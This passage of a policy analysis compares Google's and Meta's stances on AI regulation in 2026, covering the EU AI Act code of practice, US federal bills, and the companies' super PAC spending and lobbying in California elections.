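By mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from frontier developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), leading AI executives instead signed a voluntary accord with Trump on frontier model safety on September 29. Zuckerberg stood beside Trump at the press briefing that day.

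The November elections weakened the case for waiting for a friendlier Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, so the states may well act before Congress does.

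On November 19 Trahan published an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act's preemption to a floor, which would let states keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one. She has not yet released the full text, and a bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

A federal floor gives companies the federal duties without the uniformity they asked for. A company that sincerely wants one national rule could oppose it for that reason, so opposing the November version would be less revealing than opposing the June draft would have been. Google and Meta could have had a national standard that set aside state frontier laws, and by staying quiet in public they avoided showing how much federal regulation they would accept to get it.

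### What the EU asks of model developers

In the EU, Google and Meta had to take a public position. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025. These developers must document how they built and tested a model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

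The most powerful models lose that exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which the company gave away in 2024, used nearly four times that amount. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

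These duties are broad, and the Act doesn't explain in detail how to meet them. The code of practice is meant to do that. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on July 10, 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Its transparency chapter supplies a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter commits signatories to respect websites' machine-readable instructions not to collect their content, and to take steps against output that infringes copyright.

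The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, it must write a report for the Commission's AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards. It must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

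A signatory gets a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission must take its commitments into account when setting a fine. In return, the signatory gives up some freedom to choose its own methods. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code's, point by point, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

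### Meta's refusal and Google's signature

Kaplan announced on July 18, 2025, that Meta would not sign the code. He wrote that it created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

He was partly right about scope. The Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models but does not make them hire outsiders to do it. Its preamble mentions independent testing only "as appropriate". The Act also requires a policy for complying with copyright law, but the code's commitment about infringing output is more specific. Still, "far beyond" is an exaggeration. Most of the safety chapter explains how to assess and reduce systemic risk, which the Act already requires, and lawmakers had called for a code because the Act was so general.

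The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a developer that signs knows which measures the Commission will look for, while one that refuses has to guess whether its alternative will be good enough.

Meta faced uncertainty over open models, as it had in California. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. People can remove safeguards with far less. But this uncertainty comes from the Act and the guidelines, so Meta could not avoid it by rejecting the code.

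Other companies' choices also count against Kaplan's argument. By early August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer that, like Meta, publishes open-weight models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. Meta could also have signed a single chapter if it had objected only to particular measures. Kaplan did have allies among European businesses, including Siemens and Airbus, which had asked the Commission to delay the Act, though their commercial interests differed from Meta's.

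Meta was already hostile to European regulation. Zuckerberg had advocated retaliatory tariffs against it, according to *Trump's call for AI deregulation gets strong backing from Big Tech* (Pigman and Urbain, 2025). Because the US administration shared this hostility, a public refusal may have had some political value at home.

Google disliked the European rules as well. Its March submission urged the US government to resist foreign "regulatory checkpoints" on AI model development and criticized the EU's disclosure requirements by name. It also proposed that other countries accept safety tests run by a developer's home government, which for Google would mean American tests. Yet on July 30 Walker announced that Google would sign the code. He warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe, and objected to departures from copyright law, slower approvals and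 the exposure of trade secrets.

Google's signature is only modest evidence that it supports safety rules, because the Act would have bound it either way and Google DeepMind already had a safety framework. But Meta had also published a framework, in February 2025, so it can't have objected to the code for requiring one. The code added outside evaluators, reports to a regulator and specific measures that the regulator could check.

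Both choices have carried more financial risk since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum fine would be nearly $5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. Models released before August 2025, including Meta's Llama models from that period, have until August 2027 to comply. Newer models such as Muse Spark have no grace period if Meta offers them in Europe.

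Google and Meta made similar complaints about state and European rules in their letters and submissions, which commit a company to nothing, but they had to choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice. Google signed, accepting binding versions of duties that it had asked Washington to keep voluntary, which makes its preference for one national rule in the United States more believable. Meta refused, so it has to prove its compliance alone, which is harder. Its refusal is consistent with a sincere objection to the code, but Meta has yet to name a comparable set of checks that it would accept in any jurisdiction.

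## Campaign money: Meta's super PACs and the committee it funds with Google

Besides using letters and signatures to influence how lawmakers vote, companies can use campaign money to influence who gets elected. Google and Meta both put money into California's 2026 elections, though Meta committed far more.

### Meta's four committees

In August 2025 Meta announced Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, a super PAC that spends only on that state's elections. Meta gave it $20 million. Route Fifty's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) dates the transfer to July, the month the US Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Two of Meta's policy vice presidents, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, run the committee, so Meta's policy staff make its decisions, which they don't do for a trade association.

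According to Route Fifty, the committee aims to support candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. Meta said more vaguely that the money would help elect candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry". A candidate could do that by opposing an AI safety bill, but also by opposing a tax or a limit on data centers.

Meta has three more committees for state races in the rest of the country. It gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports Republicans through Forge the Future Project and Democrats through Making Our Tomorrow. Meta says all four committees support state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities". Since it funds candidates from both parties, it is evidently choosing them by their policies.

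Google has nothing comparable. ProPublica, which compiles the tax filings of political organizations, lists $46 million in contributions from Meta over two years and $1 million from Google. Meta's figure is close to the $45 million and evidently excludes the money for California.

### How large the sums are

Meta put $65 million into the California committee and the American Technology Excellence Project, about 0.03 percent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

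But the sum is very large for state legislative races. A donor can give a candidate for California's legislature at most $5,900 per election. In 2025, Meta gave up to that amount to each of 20 sitting legislators, or at most $118,000 in total. The limit doesn't apply to independent expenditures, which are money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) puts total spending on the state's legislative races at more than $128 million by October 29, 2026, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. Meta's $20 million is more than a quarter of the 2022 total.

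But Meta's committee had spent little of its money when 2026 began. It still had about $19.7 million, according to TechStory, a technology news site that cites state filings. AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into California politics in 2025, according to a CalMatters analysis that Route Fifty republished. That widely repeated total includes the transfer to Meta's committee, but at the end of the year roughly $29 million was still in the accounts of that committee and California Leads, which Meta funds with Google.

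State records show one large payment by Meta's committee for the 2026 election, and it has no obvious connection to AI. The committee gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond measure for veterans' and affordable housing, according to the list of top donors from California's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the same campaign $500,000.

The list covers only groups formed to support or oppose a particular candidate or measure, so it doesn't show what Meta's committee spent directly on candidates. According to a photo caption in a Fresno newspaper's article, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (2026), a Meta-funded committee helped candidates including Annalisa Perea, a city councilmember who won an Assembly seat. The caption doesn't specify whether this was Meta's own committee or California Leads. The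 $20 million is what Meta gave its committee, not what the committee spent on the 2026 races.

### California Leads and the race in District 67

Google's campaign money in California went mainly through California Leads. Google and Meta each gave it $5 million in 2025, and the only other donor that year was SV Angel, a venture capital firm. The committee spent $17 million on the 2026 legislative races, mostly to help moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). It started 2026 with about $9.5 million, so its donors must have added several million more.

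A second new committee, Grow California, spent $24 million on the same kind of candidate. Its main donors are the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper. Together, the two committees made 30 percent of all independent expenditures on the state's legislative races.

They spent money on the same race, for Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. In California's primaries, candidates of all parties compete on one ballot, and the top two go on to the general election. Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, had endorsements from the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. In April, her campaign's polling showed her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, a Cerritos city councilmember.

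Between April 9 and the June 2 primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. More than half came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000. Two card rooms, a type of local casino, spent $500,000 to support Briceño. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat in November.

Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido got through the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me". That is plausible because the sum was large and came late, but a losing candidate has reasons to blame the money, and the evidence for her early lead is her own polling.

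The donors' aims in this race are harder to determine. Airbnb competes with hotels and has reasons unrelated to AI to oppose a labor leader from the hotel industry. *The astroturf network goes statewide*, a critical account from the Phoenix Project, which tracks money in Bay Area politics, reports that Larsen and Draper describe Grow California as a "counterforce" to organized labor. The spending alone doesn't show whether Google and Meta joined in because of AI rules, because unions had supported other bills they disliked, or because they expected a moderate to be friendlier to business.

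### The November results

At least nine business-backed Democrats won seats in the legislature in November 2026, after Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on the races. One was Scott Sakakihara, a Union City councilmember. Technology committees and investors spent $3.41 million to help him in the primary for a state Senate seat, according to a critics' website quoted in *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (2026). Nathan Click, a strategist for California Leads, said the group does not plan to let up for 2028.

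The money achieved less in November than these wins suggest. Analysts told KQED for *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* that the technology committees mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. The money mattered most in those districts' primaries, where it could decide which Democrat would go on to a likely win. California Leads did worse when it backed Republicans against a national swing to the Democrats. Senator Tony Strickland and Assemblymember Greg Wallis lost their seats, and Ed Musgrove lost a state Senate race in San Diego.

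In the North Bay, Jackie Elward, a city councilmember from Rohnert Park with union support, won Assembly District 12 even though a super PAC had spent nearly $4 million on her Democratic opponent. The super PAC's money came from two billionaires, so critics of technology money can fairly call the result a defeat for Silicon Valley, but it is not clearly a defeat for Google or Meta. Elward also had outside help from a committee whose largest donors gave it $1,575,000, according to the FPPC.

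Accounts of "tech money" often combine spending by companies with spending by rich individuals. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, is a leading donor to a committee called Building a Better California, which gave $158.5 million to the campaign against Proposition 40, a one-time tax on certain wealthy people. That is more than nine times what California Leads spent on legislative races, but it doesn't show what Google's policy arm wanted.

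### Lobbying budgets

Meta also spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying them in 2010. Google spent more than $3.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent a little over $200,000 and $155,000, respectively.

Meta spends more in Washington than in Sacramento. Its federal spending in the first quarter of 2026, as counted by Issue One, was well above its Sacramento spending in all of 2025.

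Google spent $10 million on lobbying in California in 2024, the year of SB 1047, and nearly two-thirds less in the year SB 53 passed. It may have found SB 53, the narrower bill, easier to accept. But in 2024 Google was also fighting a bill to fund journalism, which could account for much of the difference, and the published total doesn't separate that spending from what it spent on SB 1047.

Both companies also make what California calls behested payments, which are donations to nonprofits at an official's request. Meta made 34 of them in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties. Newsom's spokesperson said that such payments do not influence the governor. Google made one, of $10,000, in June 2025 at the request of Scott Wiener, whose SB 53 was then before the legislature.

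### From spending to motive

A company's donations are an unreliable guide to its position on a bill. Wiener ran for Congress in 2026 and won, and Meta or its executives were among his donors, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks technology money in federal races. Five companies and their executives gave him a combined $34,700, a small sum that doesn't suggest Meta had come to support Wiener's bill, SB 1047. Google or its executives gave to Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed the bill.

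Jay Obernolte, who drafted the federal bill that combined preemption with safety duties, received donations from Google, Anthropic and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or from their executives. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz had disagreed sharply over SB 1047. Some of these donors may have liked the preemption, some the safety duties, and some may only have wanted a congressman who works on AI to listen to them.

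There is good evidence that Meta wanted state legislators who would regulate AI less. Donors often give a few thousand dollars to gain access to politicians, but giving $20 million suggests a purpose more strongly, particularly when the donor creates the committee itself. The timing also fits the critics' account, since Congress had just declined to block state AI laws and SB 53 was still pending. Meta has also been open about its campaign against AI regulation across the country.

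This spending is much weaker evidence about frontier AI safety, because most state AI bills concern other things. California's legislature considered more than 50 AI bills in the session that began in December 2024, and SB 53 was only one of them. Johnson and Kimelman report that technology companies also lobbied on half a dozen bills about data centers. A legislator friendly to Meta could help it with any of these, or with privacy and teen safety. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a rule about teenagers or personal data might well cost it more than a duty to publish a safety framework.

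The committees' questions to candidates would help to distinguish these aims. Questionnaires covering safety testing or incident reports would show that frontier AI mattered to the committees. There is no public evidence that they mentioned frontier AI safety in any questionnaire or advertisement.

A committee's advertisements are a poor guide to its aims, because it chooses its messages to win votes and few voters choose an Assembly member based on rules for training AI models. The Phoenix Project argues that technology-backed committees have done well in local races by supporting candidates with deep roots in the community and hiding their own ties to the industry. If that is right, a committee that cared only about AI might never mention it in public.

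Another theory is that Meta wants to use its money against its competitors. Nguyen (2025), in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, contrasts Meta's California committee with Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by other AI investors, which became public the same day. A committee with many donors has to look for policies that suit them all, but Meta's has to suit only Meta, so it could support candidates who want rules that burden OpenAI or Google more than Meta.

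Meta and Google disagree on some issues. Meta wants laws that make app stores check users' ages and get parents' approval for children's downloads, which would put the work on Google and Apple. This would be a reason for Meta to keep its own committee as well as the one it shares with Google. So far, however, there is more evidence of cooperation, since both companies paid for the same campaigns through California Leads. Nguyen describes something Meta's committee could do, and nobody has shown that it did so in 2026. If it did, that would support the commercial explanation of Meta's lobbying, but it would also mean that Meta was seeking some regulation, as long as it applied to other companies.

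### Whether the companies are buying the legislature

Some of the criticism isn't specific to AI. The CalMatters guest commentary *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California's Legislature* (2026) accuses the donors of trying to "handpick the Legislature". In the CalMatters article that Route Fifty republished, Jeremy Mack, who directs the Phoenix Project, said companies find it cheaper "to buy out the politicians" in advance than to fight them later.

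The industry replies that it is promoting its interests as any other group does. This argument has some merit. Technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups in the legislative races, but unions spent heavily too. In Assembly District 68, the FPPC lists $2,455,000 from the largest donors to a union-funded committee for Jessie Lopez. The corresponding committee for David Penaloza raised about $1.1 million, including $100,000 from California Leads. Meta also says that it never makes a campaign contribution expecting something in return.

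That last assurance addresses bribery, but the main complaint is that a company can change policy without any bargain, by helping to elect people who already agree with it. Meta openly says it chooses which candidates to support on this basis.

Meta's $20 million may have mattered even while most of it sat in the bank. Catherine Bracy, who founded TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, said that large reserves have "a chilling effect" on other legislators, who worry that a company will spend against them next time. The effect is hard to measure, because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear is unlikely to admit it. If it exists, it didn't stop SB 53, which the legislature passed and Newsom signed within weeks of Meta's announcement. It is more likely to keep legislators from introducing bills in the first place.

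If the new Democratic legislators whom California Leads supported vote against the next frontier AI bill much more often than other Democrats from similar districts, the critics will have better evidence than any spending total. They would still have to show that the committee chose those candidates for their views on AI rather than on labor or taxes.
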